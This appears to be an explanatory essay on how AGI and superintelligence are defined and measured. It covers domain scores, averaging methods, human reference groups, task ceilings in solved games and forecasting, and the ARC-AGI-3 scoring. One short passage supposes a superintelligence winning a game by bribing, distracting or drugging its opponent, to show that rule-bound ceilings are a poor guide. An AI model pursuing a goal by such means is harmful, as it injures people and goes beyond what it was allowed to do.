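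Hendrycks and colleagues' definition has ten domains, each worth 10% of the total, and divides each domain's points among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, gives 4 points for induction, 2 each for deduction and for understanding what other people know, and 1 each for planning and adaptation. In the adaptation test, the system must work out an unstated rule for sorting cards when told only "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 got full marks for everything in this domain except induction, where it got half, and adaptation, where it got none.

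| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Both models scored zero on storage, which is tested with tasks such as summarizing the ending of a novel that the user showed the system the day before. They also scored 0 out of 4 points for avoiding invented facts, which is part of retrieval.

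Hendrycks and colleagues describe each task and give examples instead of fixing a set of questions, and anyone can then grade a system by hand with the best tests available. This makes it harder for companies to train a model on the answers, but two graders may give the same model different totals. Later rescoring seems to have changed the totals only slightly. A 2025 paper quotes GPT-5's total as 58%, one point above the current figure. In August 2026, their website for the definition still showed totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, not for newer models.

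Earlier that year, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had called the term AGI "not very useful". They expected AI to acquire different abilities at different times, with no clear finish line, and advised governments to watch for specific dangerous ones, such as the ability to conduct sophisticated cyberattacks or automate AI research. The later definition sets a finish line at 100%, but the very uneven scores support the earlier complaint, because a government worried about cyberattacks would learn little from a total of 57%.

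The choice of domains also affects the total. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the ten domains with a list of sixteen broad human abilities by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, a co-author of the definition. Hendrycks and his co-authors left out six of these abilities, including smell, touch, physical skill and specialist knowledge. Omitting smell from a test of thinking makes sense, but omitting specialist knowledge is more serious for anyone interested in jobs, since it is much of what a client pays an accountant for. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept this, and say that their score measures human-level thinking and doesn't directly predict automation.

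McGrew's list also treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as a single ability, whereas the definition counts them as two domains. If the definition combined them and left the other eight domains unchanged, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to 61%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues more generally that, although psychologists developed the underlying theory without AI in mind, somebody still had to choose how to adapt the tests, how to weight them and what counts as a pass, and should disclose those choices. Hendrycks and colleagues do disclose that they chose equal weights to favour breadth, and that this is only one reasonable option.

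It is harder to decide how to treat workarounds. Users often make up for a model's lack of long-term memory by pasting everything relevant into its context or connecting it to a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions", because they use a strength in one domain to cover for a weakness in another. They argue that very long contexts are expensive and fail on work that builds up over days or weeks, and that looking up facts can't replace a memory that grows with experience. These are good practical reasons, but GPT-5 took the tests in a mode that lets it write out its reasoning before some answers, which arguably also uses language to make up for weak unaided reasoning. An employer would not mind how an assistant remembered a client's name, as long as the method was cheap and reliable.

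In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a follow-up to *Levels of AGI* from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. They admit the odd result that the same model will appear more intelligent when it has better software around it, much as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Testing the whole system is right for an employer's purposes, but less helpful to a researcher who wants to know what the model itself lacks.

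Burnell and colleagues also think that existing tests, including the Hendrycks definition, cover too little of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Their own list of ten faculties includes attention, social cognition and metacognition, which is knowing what one knows. They propose giving people and machines the same tasks under the same conditions, and keeping the questions secret. Several of the faculties do not have good tests yet, so the proposal is a plan for measuring AGI and does not score any real system.

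### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter uses "most economically valuable work" as its standard rather than a list of mental abilities, so which tasks matter depends on their market value. Morris and colleagues like that this standard is based on what a system can do and can be measured in money. They object that some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional understanding, have no well-defined price. They also point out that a system creates economic value only when somebody uses it, which the law or public opinion might prevent.

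"Most" is hard to apply because work can be counted by jobs or by pay. In an economy with 60 clerks who earn $30,000 a year and 40 engineers who earn $100,000, a system that outperforms all the clerks and none of the engineers could do 60% of the jobs, but only 31% of the work by pay. It would meet the charter's definition if we counted jobs, but not if we counted pay. Prices also change. If the system does the clerks' work for almost nothing, that work will soon be worth much less, and the system's share of economically valuable work may fall even though its abilities are the same. A tester would have to fix the prices at some date, preferably before the system went on sale.

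It is also unclear whether the charter includes physical work, which makes up a large part of any economy. Morris and colleagues infer that it doesn't, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021. If they are right, OpenAI could announce AGI while machines still couldn't build a house or nurse a patient.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a much narrower economic test, in which an AI system has several months to turn $100,000 into $1 million. This is a complicated real-world task, and the result is easy to check. But Morris and colleagues warn that a system aiming only for profit might pursue it in ways nobody wanted, and that it could pass with one lucky investment.

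### How much is "nearly all"

The usual definition of ASI also rests on performance. Hendrycks and colleagues, citing Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, define a superintelligence as something that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This definition has the same structure as definitions of AGI, but it requires a larger margin and allows a few exceptions. "Of interest" lets a tester leave out trivial or pointless domains, but it leaves open whose interest counts, so a mathematician and a poet would draw up different lists.

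Writing "virtually all" rather than "all" keeps one strange exception from disqualifying a system that has surpassed every living scientist, general and novelist. But a percentage of tasks has no meaning until someone decides what counts as one task. Translation could be a single task, or it could be 9,900 tasks if a tester takes 100 languages and counts each pair in each direction. If a list contains those 9,900 tasks and 100 others, a system that can only translate passes 99% of it.

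Testers can reduce this problem by grouping similar tasks into domains, as Hendrycks and his co-authors do. It also matters whether the failed tasks have something in common. A system that passes 95% of 1,000 tasks may fail 50 obscure, unrelated ones, which hardly anyone would notice. But if all 50 require it to remember what happened last week, it will struggle with month-long projects, because nearly all of them include at least one such task.

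### Averages, minimums and the range between them

Suppose a system scores 100% in eight of the ten Hendrycks domains and 0% in the other two, long-term memory storage and visual processing. Its average score of 80% suggests that it is most of the way to AGI, but its minimum score of 0% suggests no progress, even though it may well be the best mathematician and writer in the world.

The average can take almost any value depending on the weights. If the two failed domains count for 1% each, the total is 98%. If they count for 30% each, it is 40%. Either weighting can be defended, because the two abilities are unnecessary for translating single documents but essential for managing a two-year building project.

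Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this themselves, writing that a system with a total of 90% but a zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. This is sensible, but readers can't tell from a list of ten scores whether a system is an AGI, and newspapers will tend to quote the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different way to combine the scores. An ordinary average lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another, which he thinks is wrong for general intelligence because abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and learning needs long-term memory. He uses the generalized mean:

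$$\text{AGI}_p = \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p} \right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score in domain $i$, $n$ is the number of domains, and $p$ controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When $p$ is 1, the result is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, low scores lower the result more. The formula is undefined when $p$ is 0, so the geometric mean replaces it, which for ten domains is the tenth root of the product of the scores. When $p$ is −1, the result is the harmonic mean, which is close to zero if any score is. As $p$ falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati replaces scores of zero with a tiny positive number so that the calculation works, and averages the results over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1 to get the final score.

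The last column below applies the same method to the imaginary system with eight perfect scores.

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Eight perfect scores, two zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average ($p = 1$) | 27% | 58% | 80% |
| $p = 0.5$ | 16% | 50% | 64% |
| Harmonic mean ($p = -1$) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's final score | 7% | 24% | 28% |

Fourati supports his measure by noting that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence because the 24% and the puzzle scores measure different things on different scales, and their similarity depends on how hard the puzzles are.

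His principle is convincing, but the measure is extremely sensitive to scores near zero. The imaginary system is perfect in eight domains and GPT-5 in two, yet their scores differ by only 4 points. Fourati also considers a future model identical to GPT-5 except that its memory storage has improved from 0% to 30%. The ordinary average rises by 3 points, while his own score, calculated from his formula, rises from 24% to about 55%. Such an improvement could well be important, but a grader who is slightly generous about one memory task could accidentally produce much of that jump.

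*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) takes the strict approach within each family of abilities, such as reasoning or memory. A system's score for a family is its result on the worst set of tests in it. The paper sets a separate minimum for each family, and a system reaches a level only if it meets every minimum. A system that excels at mathematics but has very poor memory therefore can't pass on its average score. However, a single badly designed set of tests can hold back a system that deserves to pass, and someone still has to choose the minimums.

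The right method depends on what the score is for. An investor who wants to know whether AI improved this year can use the average, because it rises with progress in any domain. The lowest score is more useful for deciding whether a system can work alone for months, since one missing ability may stop it. The word "general" in AGI fits the second use better. An average of 80% is not good evidence of generality without the ten scores used to calculate it.

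### Which humans

Definitions based on performance also need a reference group, and the choice of group can matter more than any change a developer makes to the system. Suppose an AI system correctly diagnoses 75 of 100 difficult medical cases. The human scores in this example are invented.

| Reference group | Cases diagnosed | Does the system beat them? |
|---|---|---|
| Median adult | 10 | Yes |
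| Median doctor | 60 | Yes |
| Best doctor alive | 85 | No |
| Team of leading specialists | 95 | No |

A team can beat its best member because one specialist recognizes cases that another misses. Comparing a machine with a team is reasonable because hospitals already use teams for difficult cases, and a machine would have to do better than a team before a hospital could replace the team with it.

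The two definitions from Google DeepMind compare systems with different groups of people. *Levels of AGI* uses adults who have the skill in question. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (roughly a high-school diploma). A general sample works well for a mental faculty such as attention, which everybody has to some degree, but it would work badly for a learned skill. Most adults worldwide know no Finnish, so a system that knew fifty Finnish words would beat the median adult and still be useless as a translator.

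Some of these standards exclude most people. Burnell and colleagues give particular attention to systems that score above the human median in all ten faculties. The share of people who do so must be below half. It would be one in 1,024 if the faculties were unrelated, but it is larger because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. *Levels of AGI* sets a stricter standard, which no human comes close to meeting. A "Competent" general system has to match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, which means drafting contracts as well as a typical lawyer and translating Finnish as well as a typical speaker of it.

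Some well-educated adults would score below 100% on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. The example questions include an improper integral and the aims of the Congress of Vienna, and many historians have forgotten calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a full score represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the areas tested, and that a college degree is not enough. Their reference group is therefore smaller than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests.

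Whether this is a fault depends on what the definition is for. People are the only undisputed example of general intelligence, so if AGI means the kind of generality that people have, a standard that nearly everyone fails must be measuring something else. Sutskever raised the same problem about definitions that require a system to already be able to do everything. But if AGI marks the point at which machines could run an economy, it doesn't matter that no individual qualifies, because no individual runs an economy either. A company that employs lawyers, translators and engineers will compare the system with all of them.

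The most demanding definitions of AGI overlap with definitions of ASI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists one that requires AI to perform "all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans". A system that met this definition would also be an ASI under *Levels of AGI*, which only requires outperforming every human, but perhaps not under Bostrom's definition, which requires outperforming them by a wide margin.

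Such high standards are difficult to test directly. Burnell and colleagues note that any practical sample will probably miss the full range of human ability, and that the highest score in a sample is very uncertain. If 1,000 people take a test, the top score shows roughly what one person in a thousand can do, and the best of the world's eight billion people almost certainly didn't take it. Tournaments have already identified the best chess player, but nobody has run a similar search for most other tasks, so a claim that a system beats every human usually rests on a comparison with a few hundred people at most.

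## Why no intelligence can beat good play at noughts and crosses

Noughts and crosses is small enough for anyone with a computer to analyse completely. Two players take turns marking squares on a three-by-three grid, and the first to fill a row, column or diagonal wins. If we treat rotations and reflections as the same, there are 765 positions and 26,830 possible games. Sandy Douglas's program for the EDSAC computer in Cambridge could play perfectly in 1952, so no later machine can play better.

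Perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. The second player has no winning strategy. If there were one, the first player could mark any square and then follow it as if moving second, since an extra mark never hurts the player who made it. Both players would then win, which is impossible. The first player has no winning strategy either, because the second player can safely answer a centre opening with a corner and any other opening with the centre. After that, the second player only has to block lines and prevent forks, which are moves that threaten two lines at once.

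Suppose the first player takes the top-left corner, the second takes the centre, and the first takes the bottom-right corner. If the second player then takes a corner, the first player takes the last corner and threatens two lines, and the second player can block only one of them. If the second player takes an edge square instead, they threaten a line through the centre. The first player has to block it, and the two keep blocking each other until the board is full.

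A careful child can learn these replies. Against a perfect opponent, a superintelligence would draw every game, as the child would, because no better move exists.

### Room against weak opponents

A good player can still do better than a draw against someone who makes mistakes. Suppose the opponent marks empty squares at random. A first player who also plays at random wins about 58% of games, loses 29% and draws 13%. The best possible first player wins 191 games out of 192 on average and draws the other.

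The best player opens in a corner. Of the opponent's eight possible replies, only the centre avoids a loss against good play, and an opponent moving at random picks it one time in eight. The best player then marks an edge square next to the first corner, which threatens a line, and the opponent blocks it one time in six. The best player blocks the opponent's diagonal, which creates another threat, and the opponent blocks that threat one time in four. The game then ends in a draw. The probability of this sequence is $1/8 \times 1/6 \times 1/4 = 1/192$.

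Marking the opposite corner on the second move is just as safe, but it leads to a draw twice as often, in one game out of 96. Two players who never lose can therefore differ slightly in how often they beat opponents who make mistakes. A superintelligence might also learn the habits of a particular careless person. But playing first against an opponent who marks squares at random, it could not win more than 191 games in 192 unless it could predict the marks, and it could not win at all against someone who made no mistakes.

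### Superhuman, or at least optimal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), allows for tasks like noughts and crosses in his definition of superintelligence. He distinguishes five levels of machine performance within a domain (a class of problems).

| Level | Performance in the domain |
|---|---|
| Subhuman | Worse than most humans |
| Par-human | About as good as most humans, better in some places and worse in others |
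| Weakly superhuman | Better than all humans most of the time, and than most humans all of the time |
| Strongly superhuman | Better than all humans by a significant margin |
| Optimal | Impossible to improve on |

Yudkowsky defines a superintelligence as either strongly superhuman or at least optimal in each cognitive domain. It can't beat a careful adult at noughts and crosses, but it plays the game optimally, so it still meets the definition.

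Unlike the other four levels, the top level, optimal, doesn't compare a system with people. A perfect noughts and crosses program is both optimal and par-human, because most attentive adults play just as well. This is a problem for definitions that only compare systems with people. Morris and colleagues call a system Competent if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults. If 90% of those adults play noughts and crosses perfectly, a perfect program does better than only 10% of them, so on a literal reading it isn't Competent.

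Yudkowsky's rule is very strict where humans are nearly perfect. Suppose the best human proofreader finds 98 of the 100 errors in a document and an AI system finds 99. The system isn't optimal, and finding one more error is hardly a significant margin, so it fails in this domain however well it does in others.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, use a looser definition in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They define a superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every problem of prediction or of steering events towards a goal, or at least those "where there is room to substantially improve over human performance". That last condition excludes noughts and crosses and the proofreading task, and "almost" allows a few further exceptions. A system could therefore qualify while playing noughts and crosses badly, which the older rule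 would not allow. This seems a minor drawback, since a mind that excelled at everything else could easily learn the game. Deciding which tasks have room for improvement is harder, because people have often been wrong about that.

### Efficiency

Yudkowsky has also used a test, called efficiency, that doesn't require any margin. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry on a website Yudkowsky helped to found, defines two kinds of efficiency, both relative to some group of people. An agent is epistemically efficient if nobody in the group can reliably predict in which direction its estimates will be wrong. It is instrumentally efficient if its plans serve its own goals at least as well as any plan the group can think of.

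A superintelligence would not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms are in a star. But if a person had a good reason to expect its estimate to be 10% too high, the superintelligence could use the same reason to correct the estimate. Arbital compares this with share prices in a busy market. Prices often turn out to be wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably tell in advance whether they are too high or too low.

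A perfect player of noughts and crosses passes this test. Large companies don't, although they outperform any individual at many things. As Arbital points out, a company's share price often jumps when it corrects a mistake that outsiders had recognized for years, for example by dismissing its chief executive or dropping a bad policy. This result is useful because people sometimes describe companies as superintelligences that already exist.

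The test also has weaknesses. A system that equalled the best human plan in every domain but never improved on it would pass, though most people wouldn't say that it far exceeded humans. Arbital calls an agent that is efficient relative to all of humanity in every domain "almost surely superintelligent". This is a reasonable inference, since no person comes close to matching the best specialists in everything, but it doesn't follow from the definition.

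Another objection, from a reader's comment below the entry, is that neither the economic value of AI nor the difficulty of making it safe changes suddenly when a system becomes better than people in every way. A system with a few obvious blind spots could do most of the world's research, and governments would be unwise to wait until the last one disappeared. The commenter is right, but the objection applies to using efficiency as an alarm, not as a definition.

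### The game and the room it is played in

Efficiency applies within a domain, so someone has to decide where the domain ends. Yudkowsky distinguishes noughts and crosses as a logical game, which contains only the grid and the rules, from a game that two people play in a real room. In the room, a superintelligence intent on winning could distract its opponent, offer a bribe, or tamper with the opponent's drink so that even a perfect player falls asleep and forfeits on time.

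The number of ways to win in the room has no obvious limit, and people may not be able to list them. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes a stronger case, in which people don't know all the rules of a domain and might not recognize a solution even if they saw it in advance. Someone in the eleventh century who saw the blueprint of a modern air conditioner would not have understood that it cools a house, because they did not know the physics behind it.

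The task ceiling in noughts and crosses is still real. Bribing an opponent shows skill at bribery, and a tester who wants to measure skill at the game will disqualify the player. But the ceiling on play within the rules is a poor guide to what a system could achieve if its aim were to be recorded as the winner.

### Twice the human gap

Bostrom's "greatly exceeds" and Yudkowsky's "significant margin" don't specify how large the margin is. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, defines an ASI as ahead of the best people at almost every cognitive task by a margin "2x greater than the gap between the best humans and the median professional", which the group takes to mean twice as large.

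On a task scored out of 100, the median professional might score 80 and the best human 98. An ASI would have to lead the best human by twice that 18-point gap, which would mean scoring 134. A task can reveal an ASI only if the gap between the best human's score and the maximum is at least twice the best human's lead over the median professional. To meet this condition with a median of 80, the best human could score no more than about 86.

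Noughts and crosses doesn't cause this difficulty. The median professional and the best human both play perfectly, so the gap between them is zero, and so is twice that gap. A perfect program therefore meets the requirement. The definition fails on tasks that the best people have almost mastered and ordinary professionals have not, such as proofreading or reading a clear X-ray.

The figure of 134 comes from the simplest reading, in which the gap is a number of points. The AI Futures Project actually measures it by rarity. It imagines drawing an unlimited number of people from the process that produced the real population, as if from parallel Earths, and asks what share of them the AI would outperform. It then converts that share into standard deviations above the median on a bell curve. If $s$ stands for this number, the condition is:

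$$s_{\text{AI}} - s_{\text{best}} = 2\,(s_{\text{best}} - s_{\text{median}})$$

The median is defined as zero, so the AI has to be three times as many standard deviations above the median as the best human. Suppose the best human is one in a thousand, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median. The AI then has to be about 9.3 standard deviations above it, a level that roughly one person in a hundred billion billion would reach.

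This removes the impossible score, but the test still has a maximum. If one person in a million would score 100, an AI that also scores 100 ranks no higher than that person, at about 4.8 standard deviations above the mean. Even on a test without a maximum, nobody could check a rank of one in a hundred billion billion against real people. The AI Futures Project would have to assume that the bell curve keeps its shape far beyond anyone who has ever lived.

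In its model, the project applies the definition to jobs. An ASI must be able to reach the required level in 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. Whole jobs usually leave more room for improvement than single tests, since a company can nearly always have a better product or a cheaper supply chain. The project also has a milestone that requires no margin over humans, an AI that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That standard works for noughts and crosses, proofreading and company management, but a system that only matched the experts would also meet it.

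### Ceilings that come from logic

Noughts and crosses is a solved game, meaning that mathematicians have proved its result under perfect play. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta solved checkers (draughts) in 2007, after a calculation that began in 1989. Checkers has about 500 billion billion positions. Perfect play from the normal starting position leads to a draw, as in noughts and crosses, so no future intelligence will beat the Alberta program from that position.

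In some solved games, a superintelligence could lose to perfect play rather than draw. Whoever moves first at Connect Four can force a win, so a superintelligence that moved second would lose every game to a person with a copy of the solution. It would probably beat almost anyone without one.

The difficulty of computation also limits what intelligence can do. *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay from the investment firm Pebblebed, argues that discussions of superintelligence should start from these limits instead of from vague ideas of cleverness. One example is the problem of finding the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. Every known method that guarantees the best answer can take a time that grows exponentially with the number of cities. Most experts believe that no fast method exists for all cases, though nobody has proved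 it. If they are right, greater intelligence can't find one.

Pebblebed concludes that such problems will limit AI systems as they limit people. The mathematics supports a weaker conclusion, because it concerns only exact answers to the hardest cases. A delivery company can save plenty of fuel with a route 1% longer than the best one. The mathematics also doesn't show that human planners are near the limit. The earlier distinction between a logical problem and its setting applies here too, since a system that couldn't break a code by calculation might get the key by tricking an employee.

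### Headroom that people misjudged

Nobody has solved chess or Go, so players had to guess how much better anyone could become. People had studied Go for more than 2,000 years when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one in 2016. The next year, AlphaGo Zero learned the game without any human examples and, after three days of training, won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee. Even if some of Lee's moves were close to the best possible, his play as a whole clearly left a lot of room for improvement.

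*Plenty of Room Above Us*, a 2011 essay, cites arithmetic and chess as reasons to expect that machines could surpass people by as wide a margin at designing technology and at general reasoning. Chess is a fair example, but arithmetic is a less clear one. A patient person can also get a sum right, so machines are far ahead only in speed and in the size of the numbers they can handle. Noughts and crosses similarly limits the result of a game but not the speed of play, so a computer can draw millions of games while a person draws one.

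People may misjudge headroom because they mostly compare themselves with one another. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) discusses Yudkowsky's version of this idea, that the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee is immense while the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial, whether measured by evolutionary work, brain structure or performance. Chess gives mixed support. Mac Hack beat a human in a tournament in 1967, but another thirty years passed before a program won a match against the world champion, so the range of human skill in chess was not trivial to cross. Yet the champion's play turned out to be well below the best possible, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest.

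If Yudkowsky is right that humans span a narrow range of intelligence, the AI Futures Project's margin may be less impressive than it sounds. Twice a tiny gap is still small, so a system could pass that test and still be closer to Einstein than Einstein is to a chimpanzee.

A game-playing program can be strongly superhuman by its usual results and still not be efficient, because people may be able to predict some of its mistakes. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* describes chess engines as so strong that people without a computer can't detect any systematic tendency in them except to make winning moves. The equivalent claim about Go became hard to defend in 2023, when the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program usually much stronger than any professional. Researchers had used another program to find a weakness in how KataGo handled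 large encircled groups of stones, and Pelrine learned to exploit it without help from a computer during play.

### Ceilings that come from chance

In forecasting, the limit comes from the event itself. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. For an event with a true probability of 0.7, the expected scores are:

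| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

No forecaster can expect to do better than 0.21 on such events, and someone who always answers 0.6 is only 0.01 behind. Luck easily hides a difference this small, so a tester would need about 340 separate events before the expected difference was twice its typical random error.

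This comparison works only if the scoring rule rewards honesty. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, considers a rule under which a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to whatever happened. If an event's true probability is 0.7, an honest forecaster would score 0.58 on average, and one who claimed to be certain it would happen would score 0.7. The supplement recommends using the logarithm of the probability instead, though the Brier score also rewards honesty. It adds that minds with the same information tend towards the same predictions as they improve, because there is only one reality to predict. A superintelligence and an excellent human forecaster might therefore give nearly identical answers to some questions.

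But they may not have the same information, and the "true probability" of most events depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose someone discovers a clue showing that two-thirds of the events above have a probability of 0.95 and the rest have a probability of 0.2, which still averages 0.7. The best expected score then falls from 0.21 to 0.085. The earlier limit seemed to come from chance but was partly due to ignorance, and only a better forecaster could have shown this.

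### How far ahead anyone can see

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argues that the difficulty of prediction fundamentally limits intelligence. Small errors in a model of the world grow as the model runs forward, until the forecast is useless, and reducing them takes exponentially more computation. If errors double every two days, for example, measurements a million times more accurate extend a forecast by only about forty days. On this view, even a mind far more powerful than ours could not forecast much further ahead.

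In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala accepts that these limits are real but argues that people may not be close to them. His main evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that entered a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The team's best forecasters, known as superforecasters, predicted world events more accurately than professional analysts with access to secret information, although most of them had no special knowledge of the subjects. They were as accurate 300 days ahead as other participants were 100 days ahead.

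Sotala gives Brier scores on a scale that runs to 2 instead of 1, so they are halved here to match the table above. After the first year, the superforecasters scored 0.125 and the others 0.185. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters' score had fallen to 0.035. These results clearly show that most people are below the ceiling. They are weaker evidence that there is room above the best people, because an average of 0.035 leaves very little to gain on such questions. Scores also depend on how hard the questions are, so part of the improvement may come from easier questions.

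Prediction over decades looks much less promising. Sotala quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who conclude from Tetlock's earlier work that experts are no better than newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts because the task is impossible. They ask how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. *The Power of Intelligence* likewise argues that there are limits to how well a human brain's behaviour can be predicted. Headroom can therefore be small because a task is too easy, as in noughts and crosses, or because nobody can do much better than guessing.

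Lawrence's argument is convincing about distant forecasts but applies less to action. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather, because it responds to each change as it comes. A system that noticed events sooner than people and responded faster could be far more effective, even if it knew no more about the next fifty years.

### A machine made of matchboxes

People and machines may perform a task equally well but have learned it at very different speeds. In 1961 the British researcher Donald Michie built the Machine Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, or MENACE, which learned to play the game. It consisted of 304 matchboxes, one for each position in which it might have to choose a move. Each box contained coloured beads, and each colour stood for a square.

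To make a move, Michie found the box for the current position, took out a bead at random and marked the square it stood for. After a win, he returned each bead to its box with three more of the same colour. After a draw, he returned each bead with one more, and after a loss he kept the beads out. The opening box began with four beads each for a corner, an edge and the centre. If the machine opened in a corner and won, its chance of opening in a corner the next time rose from 4 in 12 to 7 in 15. If it lost, the chance fell to 3 in 11.

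Michie played 220 games against MENACE. It moved at random at first, then drew regularly, and was winning most games by the end, when Michie was taking risks to try to beat it. It learned slowly because each box was separate. Losing to a fork changed the beads only in the boxes used in that game, so MENACE had to learn the same danger again in other positions. A child who understands what a fork is can avoid all of them after a few defeats, and a program that searches every continuation needs no practice games.

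## ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning speed

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, is the fullest attempt so far to measure intelligence as speed of learning. It compares today's AI systems with people by counting the moves each needs to finish a game they have never seen. MENACE can be compared with a child in a similar way, since it needed a couple of hundred games to learn what a child learns in a few.

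ARC Prize, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, created the benchmark. Its paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), defines AGI as a system that can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". This definition requires both breadth and speed. The benchmark measures only speed, and only on puzzle games, so a perfect score leaves most human skills untested.

The two earlier versions, from 2019 and 2025, are sets of static puzzles in which the test-taker works out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the 2019 set and 90.4% on the 2025 set, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

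### The games

In each ARC-AGI-3 game, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do, what the shapes mean or how to win. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

In a public game called ls20, for example, the player carries a symbol through a maze and has to make it match a target. Some markers rotate the symbol or change its colour, energy is limited, and each refuelling station works only once. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that assumed the stations were reusable, went back to a spent one and ran out of energy.

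As in Chollet's original benchmark, the games rely only on knowledge that people seem to have from birth. They contain no letters, numbers, or conventions such as green meaning "go".

The designers also tried to keep the games different from one another. They checked whether one program could solve two games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together, which would mean the games were probably too similar. This check is a rough, practical use of the program lengths in Chollet's formula. To limit luck, they required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. They exempted the easy opening levels. For example, random play beats the first level of ls20 once in 355 tries.

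ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. ARC Prize keeps the other 110 private, using 55 to test companies' models over the internet and 55 for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and are designed to work differently.

About ten members of the public tried each game once, without instructions, at a testing centre in San Francisco. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished. A game qualified only if at least two people completed all its levels.

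### How the score works

For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who finished it by how many actions they took, and uses the median as the human baseline. It then compares the AI system's actions with that number. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the system can reason for as long as it likes between them. The score for a level is:

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

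- $S_l$ is the score for level $l$, and is zero if the system doesn't finish the level.
- $h_l$ is the human baseline.
- $a_l$ is the number of actions the system took.

If the baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 20, it scores $(10/20)^2$, or 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%.

Later levels count for more, because they combine what the player should have learned in earlier ones. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. For a game with $n$ levels, of which the system finishes the first $k$, the score is:

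$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l \, S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The left-hand fraction caps a system's score on each game at the completed levels' share of the total weight, however quickly the system finished them. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

Here is an invented game with five levels, although the real public games have six to ten.

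| Level | Human baseline | AI actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 115% (capped) | 1 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 25% | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 3 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 30 | 40 | 56.25% | 4 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0% | 5 | 0 |

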